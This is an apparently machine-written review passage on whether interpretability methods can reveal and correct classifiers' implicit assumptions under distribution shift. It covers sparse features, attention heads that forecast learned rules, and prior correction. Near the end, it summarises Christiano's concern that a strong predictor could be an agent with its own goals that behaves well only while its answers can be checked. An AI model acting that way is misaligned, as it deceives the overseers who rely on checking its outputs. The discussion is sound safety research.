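Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly it is active. The term b is a constant vector, and ε(x) is what the features don't capture. Training keeps ε small and penalizes activity, so only a few features are active for any input. People work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

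Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used this method on a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could fit the labels by using either profession or gender. For each feature, the researchers estimated how much the classifier's performance would change if the feature were set to zero, and they identified 67 important features this way. They inspected these, judged 55 to be irrelevant to the task, including some that promoted words associated with women, and switched off all 55.

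They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives accuracy in percent. The second column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50 means its answers were unrelated to gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
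| Switched off, then trained further | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Switching off the features nearly removed the unintended cue's influence, which is strong evidence that they captured it. The researchers didn't need labeled examples of male nurses or female professors to choose the features. But they had set up the confusion between gender and profession themselves, so they knew what to look for. A stricter test would use judges who don't know the cue, as Adebayo and colleagues did. The autoencoders also failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, so other cues could remain hidden there.

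If sparse features correspond to real concepts, they might help a simple classifier perform well on new data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this by training such classifiers on a language model's activations, with and without sparse autoencoders. The tests covered small datasets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and distribution shift. Sparse features sometimes helped on individual datasets, but adding them to the standard methods brought no consistent improvement. This is compatible with the result on professions, where the benefit came from people deciding which features to remove.

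### From a feature in use to its frequency

In all the successful cases, the explanation identified a feature that the classifier used. Knowing the feature is often sufficient to predict what kind of change will cause problems, but it does not reveal how common the classifier implicitly assumes the feature to be.

For example, suppose a horse classifier adds 3.18 to its log-odds for "horse" whenever a photograph has a source tag, and the tag is independent of the other evidence within each class. Since 3.18 is ln 24, this is correct if the odds of finding a tag are 24 times as high on horse photographs as on others. That is true if tags appear on 20% of horse photographs and about 1% of others, but also if they appear on 50% and 4%. The classifier's answers for photographs without tags can also be right in both cases, if the odds of a photograph showing a horse are about 1.55 times as high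 in the second. So even a perfect attribution, which reports exactly 3.18, is consistent with both pairs of tag rates.

The difference matters if someone removes all the tags, because the classifier then loses this evidence for a fifth of the horse photographs in one world and half of them in the other. Someone could find out which world the data came from by counting tags in the training data, but not from the explanation.

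Concept scores and sparse features also don't show how common the classifier assumes a factor to be. A TCAV score of 0.9 for "upright" doesn't mean the classifier assumes that 90% of mugs stand upright. Similarly, a feature for words associated with women doesn't show what share of nurses the profession classifier assumes to be men. Getting from the feature to its assumed frequency would still require solving the inverse problem.

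### Comparing explanations before and after a shift

It is also possible to compare how a feature contributes on old and new data. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation shift*, define explanation shift as a statistical comparison of the two sets of attributions. Written as a formula, it is

d(S(f, X_old), S(f, X_new))

where S(f, X) is the collection of attributions for classifier f on data X, and d is a measure of the distance between two distributions. In practice, they train a second classifier to tell old attributions from new ones. If its AUC is about 0.5, the attributions have not changed noticeably. If the AUC is higher, the second classifier's weights show which features are responsible.

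Comparing a model's attributions on old and new data can reveal changes that don't show up in its outputs. Suppose a model adds two numbers, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and then the two ranges swap. The sums are distributed as before. But the Shapley value of each number is the number minus its old average, so the first number's Shapley value moves from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5. A change in a feature that the model ignores doesn't affect the attributions, although a test of the inputs alone would detect it.

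In experiments from their 2023 preprint, the method also detected a change in how two features varied together, which tests on each feature separately had missed. The researchers then trained a model on 2014 California census data to predict who commuted for more than 20 minutes, and applied it to 2018 data. The attributions changed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, where the change was mainly due to citizenship status. All these tests used tabular data, and the researchers leave open whether the method works for images or text.

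The method needs inputs from the new distribution, though not their labels, so it can't be used before the shift happens. It also compares the new data with the old data rather than with the classifier's assumption. If that assumption was already wrong for the old data, the attributions can stay the same while the error persists.

Mougan and colleagues point out that they can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels without new labels. Shaking the box of tiles without lines causes such a change. Each picture is still as common as before, so the attributions keep the same distribution and the second classifier's AUC stays at 0.5, even though the first classifier now does no better than chance.

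## Can internals seen on familiar data predict behaviour on unfamiliar data?

Attributions before and after a shift can be compared only once the new inputs have arrived. Any earlier prediction of how a classifier will treat unfamiliar inputs has to rely on how its internals behave on familiar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether such predictions are possible. They trained 270 small transformers on a task that two rules solve equally well, then looked for internal signs of which rule each network had learned.

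### Two rules that agree on every training string

Each input is a string of up to 40 parentheses, and the network labels it true or false. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. Under the nesting rule, every closing parenthesis must also match an earlier opening one.

To apply both rules, define the depth at a position as the number of opening parentheses so far minus the number of closing ones. The counting rule requires a depth of 0 at the end. The nesting rule also requires that the depth never fall below 0. For the string `())(()`, the depths are:

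| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `(` | `)` |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The final depth is 0, so the string is true under the counting rule. But the parenthesis at position 3 has nothing to close, so the string is false under the nesting rule.

The training set deliberately leaves out strings on which the two rules disagree. Half of its strings are properly nested, like `(()())`, and therefore true under both rules. The other half have unequal counts, like `()))`, and are false under both. To see which rule a network had learned, Li and colleagues tested it on 1,000 strings with equal counts but improper nesting. They scored "false" as the correct answer, so a network that checks nesting gets 100% and one that only compares counts gets 0%. This scoring is only a convention, since the training labels support both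 rules equally.

The networks had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer. The team trained them with one of three levels of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For each combination of these settings, they trained 15 copies with different random seeds. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

### Three kinds of behavior

On the unfamiliar strings, the networks' outputs formed three clusters. Networks in one cluster counted and scored near 0%, while those in another mostly followed the nesting rule. Networks in a small third cluster answered "true" whenever the string began with an opening parenthesis. They scored about 55% because about 55% of the unfamiliar strings begin with a closing parenthesis.

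The first-symbol rule would score only about 75% on familiar strings, because it gets all the true strings right but only half of the false ones, so these networks must use something else there. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that later training suppressed it only on familiar strings. Only one-layer networks trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded weights, followed the rule on unfamiliar strings, and 18 of those 30 networks did so. One-layer networks that ended up counting also often went through a stage where they scored about 55%. If this explanation is right, a network's answers to familiar inputs may provide no evidence of the rule it will apply to unfamiliar ones.

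Li and colleagues conclude that networks either follow a rule or don't, with little in between. This fits the results for counting better than those for nesting. Of the 270 networks, 66 always followed the counting rule, but only 28 scored at least 90% on nesting, and only three scored 100%.

Depth and weight decay had the largest effects on which rule a network learned. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule, two-layer networks were the most likely to learn it, and three-layer networks varied widely. Weight decay favored counting in networks with one or three layers but nesting in those with two. The number of heads made no significant difference, but the random seed did. In extreme cases, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the training examples moved the score by more than 90 points.

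### Attention that tracks nesting

Each attention head in a transformer gives every position a weight. Li and colleagues examined these weights at the end of the string, where the network produces its label.

A position counts as a violation if its depth is below 0. A head tracks violations in a string if the weights it gives them are all higher, or all lower, than the weights it gives every other position. In `())(()`, the only violation is at position 3. A head that gives it a weight of 0.5 and every other parenthesis 0.05 tracks violations, and so does one that gives it 0.01 and the others 0.15. A head is called hierarchical if it tracks violations in at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

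Familiar strings are enough to find such heads. The string `()))` has depths of 1, 0, −1 and −2, so its last two positions are violations. A network that only counts doesn't need to track where the depth first becomes negative. If a network has a head that marks those positions, it probably processes nesting in some way.

Nearly all hierarchical heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always give more weight to violations. Sign-matching heads, which were much more common, do so only if the string ends at a negative depth, and otherwise give more weight to the other positions.

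### How well the heads forecast the rule

No one-layer network had a hierarchical head. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings scored above 50% on unfamiliar ones. But only 68% of the networks that scored above 50% had such a head, so lacking one is weaker evidence of a low score than having one is of a high score.

Li and colleagues also tested the forecast on held-out networks. In one test, they fitted each predictor to 150 randomly chosen networks and applied it to the other 120. In a harder test, they held out all 30 networks with a particular depth and weight decay. The table gives the AUC for telling networks that nest from those that don't.

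| Basis of the forecast | Random networks held out | Whole setting held out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head on familiar strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics on familiar strings | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If similar networks are available for comparison, the training settings predict the rule better than the internals do, partly because a third of the networks have one layer and are easily predicted not to nest. For an unfamiliar setting, the training settings predict the rule barely better than chance, but the internals still help predict it.

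Heads also help to distinguish networks with the same depth and weight decay. In each multilayer setting where some networks scored above 50% and others below, the median network without a hierarchical head scored no higher than the bottom quarter of those with one.

### Heads that predict a rule but suppress it

Li and colleagues tested the expectation that heads that track nesting help the network apply the nesting rule. They used ablation, disabling part of a network and observing what changes. They forced every head to spread its attention equally over all earlier positions. A transformer can in principle still check nesting with uniform attention, so the network could still follow the rule after this change.

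Disabling the heads lowered the score on unfamiliar strings in networks with violation-detecting heads, as expected, but raised it in networks with sign-matching heads. The presence of sign-matching heads therefore predicts that a network will follow the nesting rule, even though those heads suppress it.

The definition of sign-matching heads suggests a possible reason, which the experiment did not test. Every unfamiliar string ends at depth 0, so these heads give more weight to positions that are not violations. In `())(()` they give the least weight to position 3, the only position that shows the string is badly nested. A properly nested string has no violations for the heads to attend to, so the rest of the network may receive a similar signal in both cases. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar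 strings. They doubt that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay makes them more common.

But the team sorted the heads by their behavior on familiar strings for the forecast, and by their behavior on unfamiliar strings for the ablation result. This matters because 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favoring violations on unfamiliar ones. When the team used the familiar-string sorting for ablation too, ablation tended to lower the score for both types. Someone with only familiar data could therefore have made the forecast, but could not have identified the heads that suppress the rule.

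Ablation on familiar strings would not have revealed them either. It lowered accuracy there by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated, at 0.24, though that is less surprising when one of the effects hardly varies. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup mechanisms that compensate for the damage on familiar strings but become unreliable on others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that a circuit, the part of a network that produces some behavior, may compute differently outside the cases researchers validated it on.

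### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. For example, "The cat does chase the birds that do sing" becomes "Does the cat chase the birds that do sing?" A network can learn to front either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. These are always the same word in training, but they differ in "The cat that doesn't sleep does purr", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't the cat that sleep does purr?" and moving the main one gives "Does the cat that doesn't sleep purr?"

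The team looked for attention heads in the first three layers that, just before the question began, put more than 0.2 of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 networks, 59 had at least one such head. About 76% of those 59 favored the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, and they made up 85% of all the networks that favored it.

These percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 networks favored the main-clause rule, so predicting that rule for every network would have been right 67% of the time. The networks that favored it included about 45 of the 59 with the head and 8 of the 20 without it. The head therefore helps predict which rule a network favors, but much less than readers might think from the 85% figure.

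Disabling these heads changed the average score on unfamiliar sentences by less than one point, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. Sign-matching heads are therefore the only example here of a pattern that both predicts a rule and suppresses it. Li and colleagues present the sign-matching result only as proof that such cases exist.

It also isn't clear what the question-forming heads track. In familiar sentences the main auxiliary is always the first one, so a head that tracks the first auxiliary would meet the same definition. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a translation model, where a neuron could represent either profession or gender if the two always go together in training.

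### The case for causal features

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They found that features with a causal role in a model's answers predict errors better than other features. They studied mainly one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and predicted whether each of its answers was correct.

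In one of their five tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. A sensible way to solve it is to compare the price with each limit and combine the results. Huang and colleagues searched the model's activations for such intermediate results. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, copies an intermediate result from a new question into the model while it answers a familiar one. If the model is using its usual mechanism, the answer to the familiar question should change in a predictable way. Repeating this with k familiar questions gives the score

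(1/k) Σᵢ [answer i after copying = expected answer i]

where each bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If 9 out of 10 match, the score is 0.9, and the model's answer to the new question is probably right.

They compared counterfactual simulation with a linear classifier trained to recognize wrong answers from the activations at the end of the prompt, a location chosen without regard to its causal role. On familiar price questions, the linear classifier did better, with an AUC of 0.955 compared with 0.907. When the currency format changed, the linear classifier's AUC fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation's fell only to 0.856. Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions in eight of ten such shifts across the five tasks.

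The method requires someone to know roughly how the model solves the task. On familiar questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it predicted errors no better than the model's own confidence did. Some features in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

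### Do the findings conflict?

The findings of Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues mostly don't conflict, because the two groups studied different questions. Huang and colleagues predict which of one model's answers are wrong, while Li and colleagues predict which rule each of many networks follows. Other features can also be useful even if causal features have an advantage. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a linear classifier that used only background features, which lie outside the identified mechanism, reached an AUC of 0.837 on one shift.

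Huang and colleagues make a stronger claim in their discussion, that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behavior. This claim is disputed and still unsettled. Disabling the sign-matching heads changes the answers, so the networks do use them, though in a way that works against the rule the heads predict. That means they are not a clean counterexample. The question-forming heads are a better candidate, since disabling them has almost no effect. But their predictions are modest, and a backup mechanism could have hidden their role. Li and colleagues themselves argue that an ablation without effect is weak evidence against a mechanism.

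A correlation can be enough to choose between networks but not to repair one, since strengthening sign-matching heads to encourage nesting would probably make the network worse.

### Networks in separate basins

The earlier paper *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) forecast behavior without identifying any internal mechanism. It compared copies of BERT, a language model, that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier that relies only on shared words would wrongly classify "The dog was scared by the cat" as following from "The dog scared the cat".

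To compare two networks with weights θ_A and θ_B, the researchers mixed them as

θ_α = αθ_A + (1−α)θ_B

and measured the loss on familiar data as α went from 0 to 1. A barrier is a rise in the loss above the straight line between its values at the two ends. Their measure, the convexity gap, is the highest barrier on any part of the path. Suppose the loss goes from 0.5 down to 0.2, up to 0.5, down to 0.2 and up to 0.5 again. It never exceeds its value at the ends, so there is no barrier over the whole path. Between the two low points, however, it rises by 0.3, and that is the convexity gap.

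The networks formed two clusters, with small gaps within each cluster and large ones between them. Networks in one cluster tended to rely on shared words. Those in the other used sentence structure, but often wrongly treated a sentence as implying any clause or phrase it contains. On a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, a network's cluster also predicted how it handled changes in word order. Sharpness, which measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly, was a poor predictor on the sentence task.

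The clusters also differed in accuracy on familiar data, so they don't separate networks that were otherwise equally good. Familiar data alone can show that two clusters exist, but finding out which strategy belongs to each requires testing a few members on unfamiliar sentences. Like the parenthesis experiment, this study shows that an internal measurement can help predict behaviour even if nobody knows how it relates to the computation.

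### Classifiers of real images

In 2026, two groups tested forecasts on more realistic image classifiers. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) used 48 classifiers with varied designs. One of their image collections, PACS, shows seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained each classifier on three of these styles and tested it on the fourth.

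For every class and familiar style, they extracted the circuit behind the classifier's predictions. They then computed Sᵢⱼ, the similarity between the circuit for class i in one style and the circuit for class j in another. The alignment score is

average of Sᵢᵢ − average of Sᵢⱼ for i ≠ j

Suppose a classifier has two classes, dogs and horses. Its circuits for dogs in photographs and in paintings have a similarity of 0.8, and those for horses 0.6, so the average within a class is 0.7. If the two similarities between dog and horse circuits are 0.3 and 0.1, the average between classes is 0.2, and the score is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. A high score means that the classifier processes each class in much the same way across styles and uses different circuits for different classes.

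On PACS, the ranking by alignment score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on the unfamiliar style. The correlation was 0.73 for accuracy on held-out images in familiar styles and 0.58 for CKA, which compares representations instead of circuits. On two larger collections, the alignment score had correlations of 0.82 and 0.79, compared with 0.68 and 0.62 for accuracy on familiar data.

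These are the strongest results so far on real images, but they require several familiar styles. With only one, the correlations fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. Banerjee and colleagues prove that circuits must stay aligned if accuracy on new styles is perfect, but for ordinary classifiers they rely on the observed correlation. They compare different architectures and training methods, which makes large differences easier to find. They don't test whether the score can distinguish copies that differ only in random seed, such as the fifty ImageNet networks of D'Amour and colleagues. The score also doesn't identify which hidden factor causes a failure, although the individual similarities can show which classes a classifier is likely to confuse.

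In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) used the shape of the point cloud that each class's images form in a network's representation to predict how well the network would handle unfamiliar data. Networks that compressed these clouds too much tended to do worse when the researchers trained a new last layer to recognize new classes. They also compared older and newer versions of public ImageNet networks on nine other datasets. Choosing by cloud shape identified the better version in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing by ImageNet accuracy did so in 37%.

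The second figure makes the measures look better than they are. The newer versions all had higher ImageNet accuracy but often transferred worse. Always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%), though nobody could have known that in advance. The measures were also right on only one of nine datasets for the largest vision transformer. For images with added noise or changed brightness, accuracy on familiar data was the best predictor. Those changes resemble a shift in nuisance variables more than new classes do, so the method helps least with the kind of shift most relevant to this report.

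### What a forecast requires

Most of these forecasts depend on comparing many networks, which an organization that has trained or bought a single classifier may not have. Li and colleagues also warn that individual heads may matter less in larger networks, where it is harder to assign a clear role to any one head.

They could define a hierarchical head only because they already had the nesting rule in mind, and anyone who knows both rules can simply give the network the string `())(()` and see how it labels it. Looking inside would be most valuable when nobody knows the candidate rules or can produce suitable test inputs, which their experiments don't cover. Their general attention statistics are closer to that case because they don't refer to nesting, but fitting a forecast to those statistics still requires other networks whose behavior on unfamiliar strings is known. Lee and colleagues,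 who want researchers to judge explanations partly by such predictions, still consider detecting failures in advance a significant challenge.

A forecast of the rule, like an attribution, doesn't reveal the latent prior. It can show that a network ignores the order of the parentheses, but not the frequency the network implicitly assumes for badly nested strings with equal counts.

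## How can an elicited assumption be tested and, if wrong, replaced?

Suppose someone claims to have read a latent prior from a classifier, such as "one tile in five lies upside down". An implicit assumption need not be stored anywhere in the network, so the only way to check the claim is to see whether it predicts the classifier's answers that the claimant hasn't seen.

### A test that would count

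A convincing test needs two teams, builders and analysts. The builders choose a distribution for the hidden factors, generate training pictures from it and train the classifiers. The analysts get the classifiers and a description of how hidden factors produce pictures, but not the chosen distribution. They may try the classifiers only on familiar kinds of picture. They then state what each classifier assumes and commit to predictions about unfamiliar pictures before the builders reveal the answers.

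The numbered tiles show what such a prediction could look like. Suppose the builders turn 20% of the tiles upside down and cover the line in some training pictures. When the line is covered, a good classifier gives a probability of 0.8 to the digit the picture resembles, so the analysts infer e = 0.2. The unfamiliar pictures have a smudged line, and the smudge is four times as likely to come from a line on top as from one underneath. For a picture that looks like a 6, the odds that the tile is upright are then

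(0.8/0.2) × (1/4) = 1

The analysts therefore predict an output of 0.5. They would have predicted 0.83 with e = 0.05, and 0.2 with a uniform prior. The prediction could easily be wrong, since the classifier never saw a smudge in training and may not combine the evidence correctly.

Networks trained on the same data can behave differently on new inputs, so the planted distribution may not be the right answer, and the main score should be the accuracy of the predictions. The builders should train several copies of the classifier for each distribution, using different random seeds. If the copies behave differently but a method gives the same report for all of them, it is describing the training data rather than the classifier. The builders should also include some classifiers with no planted peculiarity, so that false alarms count against the method.

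The predictions also need a baseline, such as a uniform prior or, as in the parenthesis experiment, a forecast from the training settings. Another baseline is to run the classifier on a standard list of altered pictures. Elicitation is unnecessary if the relevant change is on that list, so the test should include some planted factors that the list doesn't cover.

Several of the studies discussed earlier meet parts of this design.

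| Study | Planted assumption | Analysts unaware of it | Forecast for unfamiliar data | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | A visual cue | Some participants | No | Networks that ignore the cue |
| Marks and colleagues | Gender as a cue for profession | No | No | Training on balanced data |
| Li, Kaufmann and colleagues | None, two rules left open | No | Yes, for held-out networks | Training settings |
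| Banerjee and colleagues | None | Not applicable | A ranking by accuracy | Accuracy on familiar data |
| Zhu and Griffiths | None | Not applicable | No, only for more questions of the same kind | A uniform prior |

None of them meets every part, and only Zhu and Griffiths recovered a distribution. Hahn and colleagues came closer to recovering a known latent distribution, but they used people's answers, not a classifier's.

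### Correcting for a known change

If the prior is wrong and the right one is known, Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let ν stand for the nuisance variables, p for the old prior and p′ for the new one. If the process that turns labels and nuisance variables into inputs stays the same, then

p′(y,ν|x) ∝ p(y,ν|x) · p′(y,ν) / p(y,ν)

Summing over ν gives the new label probabilities. If only the class frequencies change, ν drops out and the classifier's ordinary outputs are enough. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients gives a scan a 0.9 probability of illness, or odds of 9 to 1. In a clinic where 1% of patients are ill, the odds become 9 × (0.01/0.99) = 1/11, or a probability of about 8%.

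If the frequencies of nuisance variables change too, the correction needs p(y,ν|x), but an ordinary classifier outputs only the total over ν. The correction also divides by the old prior, so an error in the elicited assumption causes an error in the corrected output. Suppose a classifier for tiles without a line assumes e = 0.05, but someone elicits 0.025, and the box now has e = 0.5. The correct output for a picture that looks like a 6 is 0.5. The formula gives upright tiles a weight of 0.95 × 0.5/0.975 = 0.49 and upside-down tiles a weight of 0.05 × 0.5/0.025 = 1, so the corrected probability of a 6 is only 0.33. If the old prior was zero for some value of ν, the formula can't be used for that value.

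### A guarantee for every prior

Masserano, Shen and colleagues (2024) do without a new prior in *Classification under Nuisance Parameters and Generalized Label Shift in Likelihood-Free Inference*. They consider scientific simulators, where researchers know the nuisance variables of every training example but not those of a new observation. The frequencies of labels and nuisance variables may both differ between the training data and new observations, as long as p(x|y,ν) stays the same.

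Their method changes what the classifier reports. It returns the set of labels that it can't rule out, which with two classes may contain one label, both, or occasionally neither. For each label y it first divides the training frequencies out of the classifier's odds:

τ_y(x) = [p(y|x) / p(not y|x)] / [p(y) / p(not y)]

It then estimates, for each value of ν, how often an input that really has label y gets a low τ_y. For example, suppose that 5% of ill patients score below 0.4 on scanner A and 5% score below 0.1 on scanner B. To wrongly exclude "ill" for at most 5% of ill patients on either scanner, the cutoff has to be the lower value, 0.1. Neither the share of ill patients nor the share of scans from each scanner enters this calculation, so it stays valid when those shares change. In general, the method guarantees

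P(true label is in the set | y, ν) ≥ 1 − α

for every label and every value of the nuisance variables, where α is the error rate the user has chosen. It does so whatever the classifier implicitly assumes about ν. A poor assumption leads to more sets with both labels, not to more errors than the user allowed. The guarantee does depend on accurate estimates of how τ_y behaves for each ν.

Using the worst case for every input can be needlessly conservative. If a scan clearly comes from scanner A, there is little reason to use scanner B's cutoff. Masserano and colleagues therefore construct a range for ν that contains the true value with probability 1 − γ, and look for the worst case only within that range. With α = 5% and γ = 1%, the cutoff may exclude the true label in 4% of cases, and the range may miss the true ν in another 1%.

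They tested the method in three settings:

- In an artificial example, the nuisance variable controls how quickly the density of the negative class falls between 0 and 1. At its lowest setting about 38% of negative cases lie above 0.5, and at its highest only 0.7%. When the variable shifted from uniform between 1 and 10 to values close to 4, standard prediction sets contained the true label less often than promised, while the new sets kept their guarantee.
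- In simulated gene counts for two types of T cell, the nuisance variable was which of four laboratory protocols produced the data. The team had 80,000 samples and used 100 genes. Three other methods fell short of the promised rate for at least two of the protocols, and the new method met it for all four.
- In 99,850 simulated showers of particles from cosmic rays, the task was to separate gamma rays from other particles when the energy and direction were unknown. The version without a range for ν did slightly worse than a standard classifier on low-energy showers at low confidence levels. The version with a range did better at every confidence level, partly because it gave both labels for difficult showers.

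The method gives less informative answers when nothing has shifted. Restricting ν usually helps, but can make things worse if the range is wide, because the cutoff then has to meet a stricter error rate over almost the same set of values. For more than two classes, the method compares every pair, which takes 45 comparisons for 10 classes and 499,500 for 1,000. It also requires someone to have identified and recorded the nuisance variables in the training data, which is seldom done for photographs.

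### Updating a cue instead of discarding it

A nuisance variable can still be useful after its relation to the label has changed. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, give the example of cows, which people mostly photograph on grass, and camels, which they mostly photograph in deserts. If the animal's features c and the background b are independent within each class, their evidence combines as

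logit p(y|c,b) = logit p(y|c) + logit p(y|b) − logit p(y)

where logit is the log-odds. Suppose the classes are equally common, a blurred animal looks like a cow with probability 0.6, and 90% of animals on grass are cows. The odds are 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, so the animal is a cow with probability 0.93. If only 10% of animals on grass are cows in a new region, the probability falls to 0.14.

An earlier method, Stable Feature Boosting, estimates the share of cows among animals on grass in the new region without new labels. It uses the animal classifier's answers as rough labels and corrects for its known error rates. Suppose the classifier correctly identifies 80% of cows and 80% of camels, and labels 26% of the animals on grass in the new region as cows. If q is the true share of cows, then 0.8q + 0.2(1−q) = 0.26, so q = 0.1.

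This works only if the error rates stay the same and don't depend on the background. The method also assumes that the animal's features predict the label equally well everywhere, which fails if cows become more common overall. Li, Deng and colleagues therefore also learn an adjustable class prior and use the background to infer which environment an image comes from. Their proof that a model can separate animal from background requires training data from at least one more environment than there are background variables.

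### When nobody knows the right prior

If several rules fit the training data, another option is to learn more than one and choose between them later. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) describes a dataset where every husky stands on snow, although huskies on grass may turn up later. A classifier could rely on the dog's appearance or on white pixels in the lower half of the image.

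*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) trains several classifiers that fit the same labeled data but give statistically independent answers on new, unlabeled images. If half of the new huskies and half of the other dogs stand on snow, the appearance rule and the snow rule are independent and disagree on half of the images. Someone can then choose between the rules by labeling a few of the images they disagree on. This works only if the right rule is among those the procedure finds and the user has some of the new images.

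If no new data are available, one can choose a cautious default. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, consider a hidden variable u that affects both a text and its label. In their example, reviews from Amazon are mostly positive in training and mostly negative in use. The label probabilities are

p(y|x) = Σᵤ p(y|u,x) p(u|x)

This approach assumes that p(y|u,x) and the overall frequencies p(u) stay the same, while p(u|x) may change in unknown ways. The default is to replace p(u|x) with p(u), the maximum-entropy choice given those frequencies. In effect, this assumes that the text x reveals nothing about the hidden variable u.

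Suppose two equally common kinds of customer write reviews. For a certain lukewarm review that mentions Amazon, the label is positive 90% of the time if a generous customer wrote it and 30% if a strict one did. In training, generous customers write 90% of such reviews, so the best output is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. If the proportions reverse, the best output is 0.36. The default, which weights both kinds of customer equally, gives 0.60. On data like the training data, the default has a log loss of 0.58 and the trained classifier 0.44. After the reversal, the default has a log loss of 0.77 and the trained classifier 1.24.

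The default probability can't be calculated from ordinary training data without stronger assumptions, because nobody observes u. Yu and colleagues assume that whatever is shared by a text's representations before and after fine-tuning captures the stable causes of the label. They combine this stable part with surface features drawn from other texts and average the resulting predictions. They report that their version of BERT did better than standard methods when they planted misleading correlations in text. They don't claim that language literally follows their causal model, so the result supports the method more than the assumptions behind it.

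A person who can recognize an unwanted concept inside a network can also prevent the network from learning to use it. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) do this in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* by finding directions in a language model's activations that represent such concepts and removing them during fine-tuning. For a direction v of length 1, this replaces the activations a with a − (a·v)v. If v is (0, 1), for example, then (3, 4) becomes (3, 0), and fine-tuning can't reward the model for using the second number. Marks and colleagues instead removed features from the profession classifier after it had learned to use them. Neither approach needs examples from the new distribution, but someone must correctly judge which concepts are irrelevant.

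### Using people's judgment as the prior

These repairs all deal with particular factors or rules. In *Learning the prior* (paulfchristiano, 2020), Christiano wants to replace the network's prior over functions more generally. He points out that this prior depends on technical details, such as which function is easiest for the training procedure to find, so it can be far from what a thoughtful person would believe after seeing the same data.

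Christiano considers this a safety problem for two reasons. First, as Barnes explains, a model trained on questions that people can answer may learn to give the answer a person would give. On questions whose answers people can't check, it may then do the same even when it has the information for a better answer. Second, the simplest program that predicts well might be an agent with its own goals, which predicts well only as long as someone can check its answers. Christiano thinks it is unclear how serious either problem is in practice.

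His proposal is to search for a set of background assumptions z that people find plausible and that helps them explain the data. For the dogs, z could be a written guide to the breeds. The best guide, z*, maximizes

log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y|x,z)

where P_H stands for human judgments and the sum runs over the labeled images. Networks learn to imitate those judgments, so nobody has to read the whole dataset. People then use z* to label a random sample of the new images, and another network learns from these labels and handles the rest. Each network works only on the kind of data it was trained on, and people decide how to extend the lessons of the old data to the new.

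Such a guide could state a latent prior openly, for example that huskies often appear on snow but can appear anywhere. However, human plausibility judgments can determine which rule to prefer only if the data don't strongly favor the shortcut. Suppose people consider "large, fluffy and wolf-like" 1,000 times as plausible as "white pixels at the bottom". If the first rule gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 on each image and the second gives it 0.95, then 100 images favor the second by (0.95/0.90)¹⁰⁰, or about 223 to 1, so the first rule is still more probable overall. With 200 images, the ratio is about 50,000 to 1, and the shortcut becomes more probable. The proposal therefore helps most with underspecification, where both rules fit the data equally well.

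### Does the problem return one level up?

In the comments on Christiano's post, ESRogs objects that the last network, which predicts human labels, still has its own strange prior. Christiano replies that this matters much less, because people can label as many random examples from the new distribution as they need. Another commenter, wangscarpet, notes that two architectures trained on those labels would still differ on some inputs. Christiano accepts that the network will still make ordinary errors, including on images altered to fool it, and claims only that people now control how the system generalizes from one distribution to another.

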